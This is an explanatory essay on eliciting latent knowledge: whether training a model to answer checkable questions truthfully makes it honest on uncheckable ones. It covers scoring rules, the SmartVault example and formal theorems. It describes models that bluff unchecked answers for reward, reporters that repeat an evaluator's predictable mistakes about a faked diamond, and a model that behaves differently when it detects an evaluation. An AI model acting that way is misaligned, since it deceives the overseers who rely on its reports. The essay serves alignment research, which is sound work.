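# Does training an AI to report truthfully on questions that can be checked make it truthful on questions that cannot?

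## What does a truth-rewarding score reward, and which questions does it miss?

Developers often train an AI model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends on whether an answer turned out to be true, training pushes the model towards true answers. This works only when someone eventually finds out the truth. But people also want to ask a capable model what a policy would have done, whether a program hides a flaw that no engineer can spot, or why the model gave a certain piece of advice. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, don't yet know whether truthfulness learned on checkable questions carries over to questions like these. Part of the groundwork comes from older work on how to score forecasts.

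### Scores that make honesty pay

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". For a yes-or-no question, let p be the forecaster's stated probability of yes, and let y be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. The Brier score is (p − y)². The logarithmic score, which goes back to Good in 1952, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer, which is −log p for yes and −log(1 − p) for no. Both are losses, so lower is better, though some authors flip the sign so that higher is better.

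A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects to do best by stating what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let q be the probability that the forecaster actually believes. Then the expected loss from reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q.

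Suppose the forecaster believes the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7. The table gives the expected loss for four possible reports and includes absolute error, |p − y|, for contrast.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening gets the best expected score by claiming to be certain it will.

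Proper scores now serve as training rewards for language models. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions built from news events, such as whether a candidate would win a particular election. The model saw only information from before a cutoff date, stated a probability, and was scored against the outcome. When the reward was the Brier score, its average Brier loss on 965 new questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165. The experiment compared five strictly proper rules, which produced noticeably different forecasters. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.110 to 0.043 under the logarithmic reward, but only to 0.095 under a rule that concentrates on forecasts near one half. Most of the comparison rests on one training run per rule, so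 the ranking of the five is uncertain. Still, propriety determines only which report is best, not how close a finite amount of training will come to it.

Language models usually give plain answers without probabilities, and a simpler reward works for those. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note that if a developer rewards correct answers and can always tell which are correct, a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it thinks most probable. Suppose a model thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the answer is "yes", and it gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is then 0.7 for saying "yes" and 0.3 for saying "no".

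### When no outcome arrives

All of this assumes that y eventually turns up. Turtel and colleagues made sure of it by excluding every question that they could not resolve unambiguously. To see what happens without that filter, add an indicator R, equal to 1 if the scorer eventually obtains an outcome or a correct label and 0 if not, so that the loss becomes R(p − y)². Suppose that the question resolves with probability r, whatever its answer and whatever the forecaster reports. The expected loss is then

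r[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)].

For any r above zero, the best report is still p = q, but the expected penalty for reporting anything else shrinks with r. A forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 1 adds 0.09 to their expected penalty if the question always resolves, and only 0.0009 if it resolves one time in a hundred. At r = 0 the expected penalty is zero for every p, so reports of 0, 0.7 and 1 all score the same. Because the total score is a sum over questions, two forecasters who give the same reports on every question that resolves finish with equal scores, even if they contradict each other on all the rest. Replacing the Brier score with another rule does not help, because R multiplies that rule's score by zero too when a question does not resolve.

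A question is resolvable if the scorer eventually obtains an outcome or a correct label for it, and unresolvable if it never does. In the calculation, whether a question was resolved did not depend on its answer, but often it does. For example, a test can show that a program has a bug, but passing tests does not show that it has none. Suppose a forecaster thinks a program has a bug with probability 0.3, and testing has a 50% chance of finding the bug if there is one. If the scorer counts only programs whose bugs are found, every scored program is buggy and the best report is 1. If the scorer instead records every program that passes as correct, the best report is 0.15, the probability that testing finds a bug. Under both schemes, the best report differs from the forecaster's actual belief. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, describe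 a similar problem in prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes: without a fixed resolution criterion, a market on whether a sentence is true often amounts to a market on whether somebody will prove it.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) turned the program example into an experiment. They trained two small language models to judge Python functions, half of them correct and half with a single planted error. A verdict of "buggy" earned a reward r if the model also supplied an input on which a checker confirmed the failure. A verdict of "correct" earned a reward b without any check. Hidden tests could have checked it, but the experimenters left them out of the reward so that each planted error would stand for a bug that tests miss. Calling a buggy function correct is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r only if the model supplies an input that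 makes the function fail. Before this training, one of the models succeeded in 73.5% of such attempts, so if r and b were equal, bluffing had the higher expected reward.

The break-even point is where the success rate times r equals b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no run that started above break-even ended with the model bluffing nearly always. Some runs that started slightly below it also avoided this outcome, because practice made the honest attempts succeed more often. The score therefore leaves unrewarded answers unconstrained, but training can instill an answer that is rewarded without being checked, whether or not it is true.

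### Five ways a question can fail to resolve

Some outcomes come too late. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The world will settle the number, but long after anybody could use it to reward a forecaster or train a model. (Their proposal is to score forecasters against each other's forecasts instead.)

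Counterfactual questions cannot be settled even then, because only one branch of history happens. The same paper gives the example of whether a mask mandate would reduce deaths from COVID-19. A forecaster could predict deaths with a mandate and deaths without one, and be scored on whichever condition comes about, but the difference between the two forecasts need not be the mandate's effect. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still honestly predict more deaths with a mandate. The scoring is also a problem because, as Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) point out in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, markets meant to guide a decision require the decision-maker to randomise, leaving every action some chance of being taken. In the notation above, r must stay above zero on every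 branch.

There are also present facts that no human involved can check. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that reads a weather station's reports of temperature, rainfall and wind and must say whether the sun was shining. The AI may be able to infer a good answer from these readings, but the station has no sunshine gauge, so the developers have no measurement to check the answer against. Friedl and colleagues call such a variable latent for the developers, and the training reward cannot depend on it directly.

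For some questions, the label is only somebody's fallible judgement. Srinivasan and colleagues mention social media platforms, which must decide whether a piece of content is misinformation. The propriety proof still holds with the moderator's verdict in place of y, so the best report is the probability that the moderator will judge the content to be misinformation. Where moderators make predictable mistakes, this differs from the probability that the content is false.

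The last kind of question is about the model itself. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 report on standards for AI speech, gives the example "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" and calls statements of this sort "self-regarding". Until there are reliable tools for reading a model's internal workings, an evaluator has only indirect evidence about them, such as whether the model's behaviour fits the beliefs it claims to have.

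None of these boundaries is permanent, because they depend on what the scorer can find out. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but Friedl and colleagues observe that the planet stayed latent for them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. Better instruments will let scorers check more questions, though probably not all of them.

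### Truthful and honest

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it states what the answerer believes. *Truthful AI* defines both properties for whole systems and calls a system undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but honesty alone is not enough. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen are wrong, a referee who repeats their call is honest but mistaken. Someone who means to mislead can also say something true by accident because they have the facts wrong.

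A score depends on a forecaster's report and the outcome, not directly on the forecaster's belief. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only because the forecaster's belief is the best guide to the outcome it has. Friedl and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the environment, that once a system is capable enough and observes enough to identify the right answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Nobody can measure truthfulness on an unresolvable question, but it still makes sense to ask for honesty, provided that the model has something worth calling a belief.

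Whether it does is contested, but there is a workable test. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the answer a model gives consistently under neutral questioning as its belief. It then puts the model under pressure to say otherwise, for instance by asking it to write a misleading press statement, and records a lie when the statement contradicts the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the second correlation may well not hold for current ones. It does show that models can know more without being more honest about what they know. Every proposition in the benchmark had a known answer, so the results don't show how the same models behave when no answer is known.

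### What settles the remaining answers

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the plan that many people have in mind when they hope that honesty will carry over to questions that can't be checked. A developer trains an AI on some task, such as making money, and also trains it to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the developer's account. The training questions are ones that humans can reliably answer. The reporter is the system, or the part of a system, that learns to answer questions about what the model knows. Christiano hopes that the reporter learns to state what the model knows and keeps doing so on questions that humans can't reliably answer. He worries that it learns to predict what humans would say, which scores just as well on the training set.

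A trained model produces all of its answers with the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), so training it on one question changes its answers to others. The earlier algebra left this out by treating each report as a separate choice. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step on one question shifts the answer to another in proportion to the overlap between the directions in which the weights would have to move to change each answer. This holds whether or not anybody scores the second question.

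The effect can be large. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the reward for confirmed bugs at three times the break-even level, their two code models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time, even though "correct" was the only verdict that earned any reward on those programs. The reward on buggy programs had overridden the reward on correct ones, so there is little reason to expect answers that earn no reward to remain unchanged.

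Which way a model's answers to unscored questions move depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training process favour one rule over another when both fit the training data equally well. For example, the line y = x passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any value of c, since the extra term is zero at each of the three points. At x = 3, the line gives 3 and the curve with c = 1 gives 9. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses polynomials of this kind to explain how very flexible models can still predict well. If the fitting procedure penalises higher-order coefficients more heavily, it will settle on the straight line, although it could have represented any of the curves.

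That preference helps if the truth is a straight line, but the three points cannot establish that it is. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the general point that deductive logic alone forces no relation between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not. This is tolerable in ordinary curve-fitting, because somebody can measure the value at x = 3 and reject the rules that predicted it wrongly. Nobody ever takes that measurement for an unresolvable question, so the reporter's answer depends on which of the many rules that fit the checked answers training favoured. What determines which rule training favours, and can a developer influence this without being able to check the answers?

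## Why can two different reporters earn the same score?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary case in which an honest rule and a dishonest one fit the same checked answers. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but the vault has too many other sensors and actuators for them to operate, so an AI runs it.

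The core of this AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show if the vault carried those actions out. People watch some of the predicted videos and rate how good they look. The developers train a second model to imitate these ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video the second model rates highly. Nobody has to understand the actions, so the vault can use defences that its owners could not have designed.

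A video can look good even when the diamond is gone, so swapping the diamond for a convincing fake gets the same rating as stopping the thief. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, retells the case with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge".) The owners could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this, because a system that searches over sophisticated enough plans may find one that fools the extra cameras too.

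The developers would rather ask the AI. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show afterwards, the predictor's internal calculations must account for the tampering. They therefore attach a reporter, a second output that shares those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

To train the reporter, the developers need scenes where they already know the answer. They let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can work out everything that happened from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI sometimes tampers with a sensor, but so clumsily that everyone notices. Suppose every label in this training set is correct. The developers hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a much stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer tell what happened.

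### Two rules that fit every label

To describe what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for the values of each variable given the variables that point to it. Real models are messier, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a training method should work in a case this simple.

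The predictor's variables may look nothing like a person's. The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". An honest reporter translates between the two. It finds the diamond among the points in space and works out which of the person's values matches that position. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

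The evaluator simulator, also called the human simulator, takes much less from the predictor. It uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and works out what a person would conclude from them. The table compares the two reporters on four scenes.

| What happens | What the video shows | Honest reporter: is the diamond there? | Evaluator simulator: is the diamond there? | Label |
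|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber visibly covers the lens and takes it | A hand, then darkness | No | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes | None that anyone can trust |

The training set contains only the first three kinds of scene. The two reporters give the same answers on those scenes, so they have the same loss, whatever formula the developers use to score answers against labels. They differ on the last kind, which is the sort of case the developers built a reporter for. If training produces the evaluator simulator, the search procedure can again select plans that fool the camera.

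Many other rules fit the training set too, but more data usually rules them out. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of a language model that learns to reject superstitions about broken mirrors and cracks in the pavement. It might have learned to answer "nothing happens" to every question, including one about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. A few training examples about sockets would rule that out. More labels from the same people would not rule out the evaluator simulator, because it reproduces the process that generated the labels and so fits new labels as well as old ones.

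### The simulator needs no wish to deceive

The argument holds even if the evaluator simulator has no desire to please people and no intention to lie. Christiano and colleagues also give a version of the problem in which both reporters are short computer programs. Its world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks individual cells, but people see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid. From changes in these counts, they have learned to recognise several kinds of object, including a group of five live cells that moves diagonally.

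When asked whether such an object will be at a certain place and time, the honest program looks for the five-cell pattern in the predicted grid. The other program converts the grid into block counts, makes the inference a person would make from those counts, and gives the resulting probability. Neither program contains a goal. Their answers agree wherever the counts determine what is in the grid, and can differ otherwise.

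*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post about this confusion, goes further and claims that the typical bad reporter works out answers for itself, in roughly the way people do, rather than predicting what people would say. On this account, it learned to do so because this was easier than learning to read the predictor, and it gets hard questions wrong because it isn't capable of answering them. Christiano had earlier raised the possibility, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, that if the AI's main task already involves predicting people, the reporter can reuse that machinery to predict what they would say. The mechanisms differ, but in both cases the reporter's answers are limited by what people can work out.

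The reporter's answer "yes, the diamond is there" is dishonest if the predictor represents the theft, because the system as a whole has not stated its own best estimate. If no part of the system represents the theft, the same answer is an honest mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model has the information needed to answer correctly. The best evidence for the last condition is that the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while reporting that the event did not happen.

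### What happens when the evaluator can be fooled

So far the labels have all been correct. Now suppose a scene with a good fake gets into the training set. The model gives a probability of 0.1 to "the diamond is there". It also predicts a 0.95 probability that the evaluator, who sees only the video, will accept "yes". The developers don't know the truth, so they compute the Brier score from the evaluator's verdict.

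The calculation is the same as in the previous section, except that the evaluator's verdict replaces the outcome. If a is the probability that the evaluator accepts "yes", the expected loss from reporting p is (p − a)² + a(1 − a). The table shows each reporter's expected loss when it is scored against the verdict, and what that loss would be if the developers could score it against the truth.

| Report | Expected loss against the evaluator's verdict | Expected loss against the truth |
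|---|---|---|
| 0.10, the honest report | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 0.95, the evaluator simulator's report | 0.0475 | 0.81 |

When both reports are scored against the verdict, the honest one receives a penalty about sixteen times as large as the simulated one's. As with the moderators who judge misinformation, the score rewards predicting the verdict well.

By contrast, the evaluator is always right on scenes from the original training set. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.98 to the diamond being there in one of these scenes. Since the evaluator will accept "yes" exactly when the diamond is there, the model must also assign 0.98 to the evaluator accepting "yes". Both reporters therefore answer 0.98, and each has an expected loss of 0.0196. In general, if q is the model's probability that the diamond is there and a is its probability that the evaluator accepts "yes", the honest reporter's expected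 loss is higher than the other reporter's by (q − a)². This difference is zero when q and a are equal, as they are when the model assigns no probability to the evaluator being wrong, and positive otherwise.

A single labelling error that the model can predict is therefore enough to give the evaluator simulator the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues make this point, and *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates it with a long list of answers, all correct except one. Only the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" fits the whole list.

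How much one error matters in practice is less clear. If one training scene in a thousand is like the fake diamond, the honest reporter's average loss is higher by only 0.7225/1,000, or about 0.0007. Developers often add to the loss a penalty for some other property of the model, such as complexity. If that penalty happens to favour the honest reporter by more than 0.0007, the honest reporter still has the lower total loss. Christiano and colleagues likewise argue that a training method that favoured honesty when the data were perfect would also tolerate some small amount of error.

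Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful about keeping errors that low. A developer could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and could train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. If a few examples had an unusually large effect on how the reporter answers confusing questions, people could recheck or discard them. A reporter that needed only 10,000 examples could be trained without any errors if the error rate were well below one in 10,000, whereas one that needed a billion examples would require a rate of about one in a billion. They think even that could be achievable, provided that people can decline to judge whenever they are unsure.

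Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier discussion of the problem Christiano and colleagues cite, does not share this optimism. He concentrates on flawed labels and expects them to cause trouble once AI systems are powerful enough. Christiano and colleagues reply that even perfect labels would not be enough, because the two reporters would then earn the same score.

### The tie as a theorem

Friedl and colleagues formalize both halves of this argument, the flawed labels and the perfect ones, using causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets with two additional kinds of node, one for a decision an agent makes and one for the utility it receives (in training, the reward). An arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes when it decides.

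In a diagram of the vault, whether the diamond is there affects the video and the predictor's calculations. The reporter observes both and chooses an answer. The evaluator watches the video and judges whether the diamond is there. The reward is 1 if the reporter's answer matches that judgment and 0 if not. One diagram represents how the world works, and another represents how the reporter believes it works. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to the reporter's own diagram, given what the reporter observes. For example, if the reporter assigns a probability of 0.1 to the diamond being there, the honest answer is "no".

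Friedl and colleagues also define an agent as robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every one of them. The situations differ in how some of the variables get their values. For example, one might have clumsier thieves and another a worse camera.

Theorem 4.1 is the result mentioned earlier, that the honest answers of a capable and well-informed agent are exactly the true ones. The proof builds on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which shows that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it. The closer the agent comes to the best possible performance, the more accurate the model must be.

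Suppose an agent earns 1 for a correct answer to "Is the diamond there?" and has no other information. The diamond is there with probability x. Now suppose that, with probability m, somebody makes sure it is there, and otherwise leaves things as they were. The chance that it is there becomes m + (1 − m)x, and an agent that always picks the better answer will switch from "no" to "yes" when this passes one half. If it switches at m = 4/9, then x must be 0.1. An agent that switches at the right point for every such mixture has the probabilities right, and an observer could work them out from its decisions. Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this, which recovers the arrows between variables as well as the probabilities.

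The rest of the proof of Theorem 4.1 assumes that the agent's observations settle the question, so the correct answer has probability 1 in the true diagram. A capable agent's probabilities are close to the true ones. If the error is below one half, the agent gives the correct answer a probability above one half. That answer is then its best guess, so the agent tells the truth by stating its best guess. The assumption about observations is demanding because they must leave no real doubt.

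By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, its best guess about the evaluator's verdict would differ from its best guess about the truth. In the fake diamond example, answering "yes" earns an expected reward of 0.95 and answering "no" earns 0.05, so an agent that maximises its reward answers "yes". A robustly capable agent maximises its reward by definition, and by the earlier result it has an accurate picture of what happened to the diamond, so it gives an answer it does not believe.

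Random mistakes are less harmful. Imagine an evaluator who reverses the correct verdict at random one time in ten. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 should expect the evaluator to accept "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the model has to pick one answer, "yes" is still the best choice and the honest one. But if it reports a probability and is scored with the Brier score, its best report is 0.82 instead of 0.9. Friedl and colleagues study single answers, so their theorems don't cover this second effect.

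The analysis of perfect feedback begins with the proof of a general lemma. The lemma compares any reward that the developers use in training with a rival reward. The two rewards have exactly the same best behaviour in every training situation, but very different best behaviour somewhere else. An agent that does as well as possible by the rival reward everywhere also gets full marks by the developers' reward during training. A training process that might return any agent with full marks might therefore return this one, which would do badly by the developers' standard outside training.

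Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to reporters, comparing a reward for giving the true answer with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no errors in training, the same answers are best under both rewards there, but the best answers differ in any other situation where the evaluator is wrong. So a training process that does not favor some robustly capable agents over others may produce an evaluator simulator, even though every training label was correct.

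### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 5.2 states that training may return an evaluator simulator, but not how likely this is. The proof only constructs a simulator that training could return. The result would hold whether training produced honest reporters 99 times out of 100 or almost never.

The condition of indifference is also weaker than it sounds. Friedl and colleagues call a training process indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either, though it may in fact be much more likely to produce one of them. A critic could object that this puts the conclusion close to the premise, since developers who can't rule out the evaluator simulator can't be certain of an honest reporter. The useful part of the theorem is that perfect feedback doesn't help them rule it out. The paper's abstract omits the condition and states that no training strategy based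 on feedback and behaviour alone produces an honest agent with certainty. That is too strong if developers know enough about the process to rule out the simulator on other grounds.

Theorem 5.1 uses the word "every", but it too has a gap. The proof shows that a robustly capable agent must repeat the evaluator's predictable mistakes in training. An agent that repeats those mistakes but is honest about everything else also earns the maximum reward in training, and it could remain honest in situations that training never covered. Friedl and colleagues describe bad generalisation as guaranteed here, but the proof guarantees only the dishonest answers in training. An honest rule with a list of exceptions might be unnatural for a model to learn, but that would again be a fact about inductive bias.

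The proof also depends on the agent believing the correct answer, since otherwise its false statement would be an ordinary error. This belief follows from a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which holds only under certain conditions. The agent must do nearly as well as possible under every mixture of a large class of changes to the environment, which no finite training run could test. At least one change must alter which decision is best. The theorem also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects how much the reward varies but never its average, because an agent's decisions reveal nothing about such a variable.

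Another of these conditions is that the agent's decision must not influence the parts of the environment that determine its reward. That is reasonable when a reporter labels finished videos, but it fits the vault badly because the owners intend to act on the reporter's answers. If the reporter warns that a plan involves a fake, they will reject the plan, and the diamond may stay where it is. Friedl and colleagues note that later work extends the theorem to some cases like this.

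The largest simplification is that the agent and the developers share one set of variables. Friedl and colleagues assume that "the diamond is there" is a variable in the agent's model, as it is in a person's. For Christiano and colleagues, much of the difficulty is that the agent's model might have no such variable. It might represent atoms, or abstractions that people have no words for, and someone would then have to decide which pattern in it counts as the diamond.

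Theorem 5.2 would be no less worrying without this assumption. If perfect feedback doesn't guarantee an honest reporter when everyone agrees on the variables, there is no reason to expect it to when they don't. Theorem 4.1 depends more on the assumption, because without shared variables it is unclear what the agent's honest answer would be, so the theorem can't guarantee that the answer is true.

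### Why a perfect test record does not settle the matter

These results limit what testing can show. Suppose a developer initially thinks a reporter is equally likely to be honest or an evaluator simulator. The reporter then correctly answers a thousand resolvable questions that the evaluator would also have answered correctly. Both kinds of reporter would have given those answers, so by Bayes' rule the odds are still even, and another million such questions would not change them. The test does show that the reporter is competent on questions of this kind, but it can't certify that the reporter is honest on others.

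This is one case of a wider limit on what behavioural tests can show. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is under evaluation, passing a finite set of tests shows only that it belongs to a class of models that would all pass, some of which behave differently elsewhere. As a demonstration, he fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when its prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. Its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied that it was being evaluated. An evaluator simulator would be harder to detect because it doesn't need to recognise tests. It applies the same rule to every question and gives wrong answers only where the evaluator would be wrong.

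*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise some measure of patients' health. The AI might have learned either of two causal models. In both, the first treatment succeeds for 40% of patients and the second for 60%, and the relationship between success and blood pressure is also the same in both. Suppose every patient is then given another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. In one model, the success rates become 20% for the first treatment and 80% for the second, so an AI that had learned this model would choose the second treatment. In the other model, they become 80% and 40%, so the AI would choose the first. Nothing in the AI's past behaviour shows which model it has learned.

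Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which an observer can use an AI's past behaviour to rule out some of its choices in a new setting. The condition is easier to satisfy if the new setting resembles circumstances that were common before. But their analysis deals with uncertainty about what the AI believes, and with a reporter we are also uncertain about how it turns beliefs into answers. Even someone who knew that the predictor represented the theft could not tell from the training record whether the reporter would mention it.

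Developers can make their tests harder by finding questions that fool one evaluator but not another. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the vault and try to deceive the people watching. The operator knows what they did, so they can supply the correct label. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the question wrong, while an honest reporter whose predictor has detected the trick gets it right, so the two earn different scores on this question.

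That eliminates reporters that simulate a careless observer, but a reporter could instead simulate an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would match the operator's labels whenever the predictor had detected the trick, and when the predictor had missed it, the honest reporter would be wrong too. This simulator would still fail on an attack that no person could have thought of, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through an unfamiliar property of transistors.

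Christiano and colleagues apply the same argument to people who have AI systems to help them investigate. Better evaluation leaves fewer questions on which a simulator can mislead, and that may be enough for many practical purposes. But the remaining questions by definition have no correct label, so labels alone can't rule out a reporter that simulates the best available evaluator.

Breaking the tie therefore requires other information, such as how the reporter computes its answers or which rules training tends to find among those that fit the labels. Christiano and colleagues look for a feature of the computation, such as its complexity or running time, that developers could penalise and that would be greater in an evaluator simulator than in an honest reporter.

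## Is honest reporting the simpler thing to learn?

People who expect honesty to carry over to questions that can't be checked often think training will favor honest reporting over alternatives that fit the training data equally well, because honest reporting is simpler. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives his impression from seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers. He thinks a large fraction of the optimists expect to find some strategy that gets smart enough models to report their beliefs instead of gaming the loss.

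One argument that honest reporting is simpler to learn is that the predictor already computes what happens in the vault, so an honest reporter only has to translate those results into language. An evaluator simulator has to contain a person's concepts, the person's beliefs about how those concepts are related, and a procedure for drawing conclusions from a video. If training favours simpler rules, it should produce the honest reporter.

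Christiano gave two replies in 2021. The first was that predictable label errors favour the simulator. The second was that a model that already predicts people can reuse that machinery. Training can then produce a simulator just by connecting the reporter to the existing model of a person, whereas it may have to build the dictionary from scratch.

Christiano illustrated the second reply with made-up numbers, measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Suppose the model's picture of the world takes a trillion bits to specify, the dictionary takes 10,000, and the instruction to output what a person would say takes 1,000. Both reporters use the same trillion-bit picture, so the simulator is simpler by 9,000 bits, even though it relies on a complete model of a person.

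Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the problem with Christiano, argues in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* that the honest reporter may also be able to reuse parts of the model. A model of the world that includes people must contain a lot of information about how people use words, and the dictionary could reuse it. Hubinger finds it very plausible that this would make up the whole difference. But it might not if the model represents people as collections of neurons, since it would then be hard to read off what their words mean. Or the model might represent how people reason in language, including their mistakes. The simplest way to reuse that would be to copy the mistakes too, which would make the reporter no more truthful than a simulator.

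Christiano and colleagues later gave the reuse argument less weight. Even if a developer found a way to stop the reporter from using the predictor's model of people, the reporter could learn its own model, which might be simpler than the dictionary.

### What a predictable error costs

Description length puts label errors and simplicity on the same scale. The idea is to count the bits needed to specify a rule, and then add the bits needed to specify the labels for someone who already has the rule:

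total = L(rule) + the sum over all labels of −log₂(the probability the rule gave to that label).

The second part is the logarithmic score again, with logarithms to base 2. Each label adds nothing to the total if the rule gives it probability 1, and one bit if the rule gives it probability one half.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and 20 of them are wrong in a way that an evaluator simulator predicts perfectly. The honest reporter treats the errors as noise, so it gives its own answer a probability of 0.98 each time. Encoding the labels with the honest reporter takes 0.029 bits for each of the 980 correct labels and 5.64 bits for each of the 20 wrong ones, a total of 28.6 + 112.9, or about 141 bits. Encoding them with the simulator takes no bits beyond those needed to specify the simulator. The simulator therefore has the shorter total description if specifying it takes fewer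 than 141 bits more than specifying the honest reporter.

That is only about as much information as 18 characters of uncompressed text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) offers another comparison. It measured how many bits of random text a small set of added weights could store during fine-tuning. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, they stored at least 2 bits per added weight, so 141 bits would fit into about 70 of them. Storing random text is not the same as specifying a rule, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

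The table shows how many bits the honest reporter pays for the labels as the dataset grows.

| Number of labels | 2% wrong | 0.1% wrong | One label wrong | None wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 141 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1,414 | 114 | 15 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 141,441 | 11,408 | 21 | 0 |

At a fixed error rate, the number of bits needed to specify the label errors grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the number needed to specify each reporter stays the same. So if the simulator is more complex by 5,000 bits, the honest reporter has the shorter total up to about 35,000 labels at a 2% error rate, or about 440,000 labels at 0.1%. Beyond that, more labels of the same quality favour the simulator. If the whole dataset contains only one error, specifying it takes only a few more bits each time the dataset grows tenfold.

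With no errors, the label cost is zero for both reporters however many labels there are, so the whole comparison rests on L(rule).

The 141 bits are a kind of upper limit, because the honest reporter doesn't have to treat the errors as noise. If all 20 errors involve convincing fakes, a reporter could follow one special rule for those cases and be honest otherwise. If that rule takes 60 bits to specify, the simulator's advantage is 60 bits instead of 141, and it stops growing with the dataset. But each new kind of mistake needs another exception, while the simulator covers them all without extra bits.

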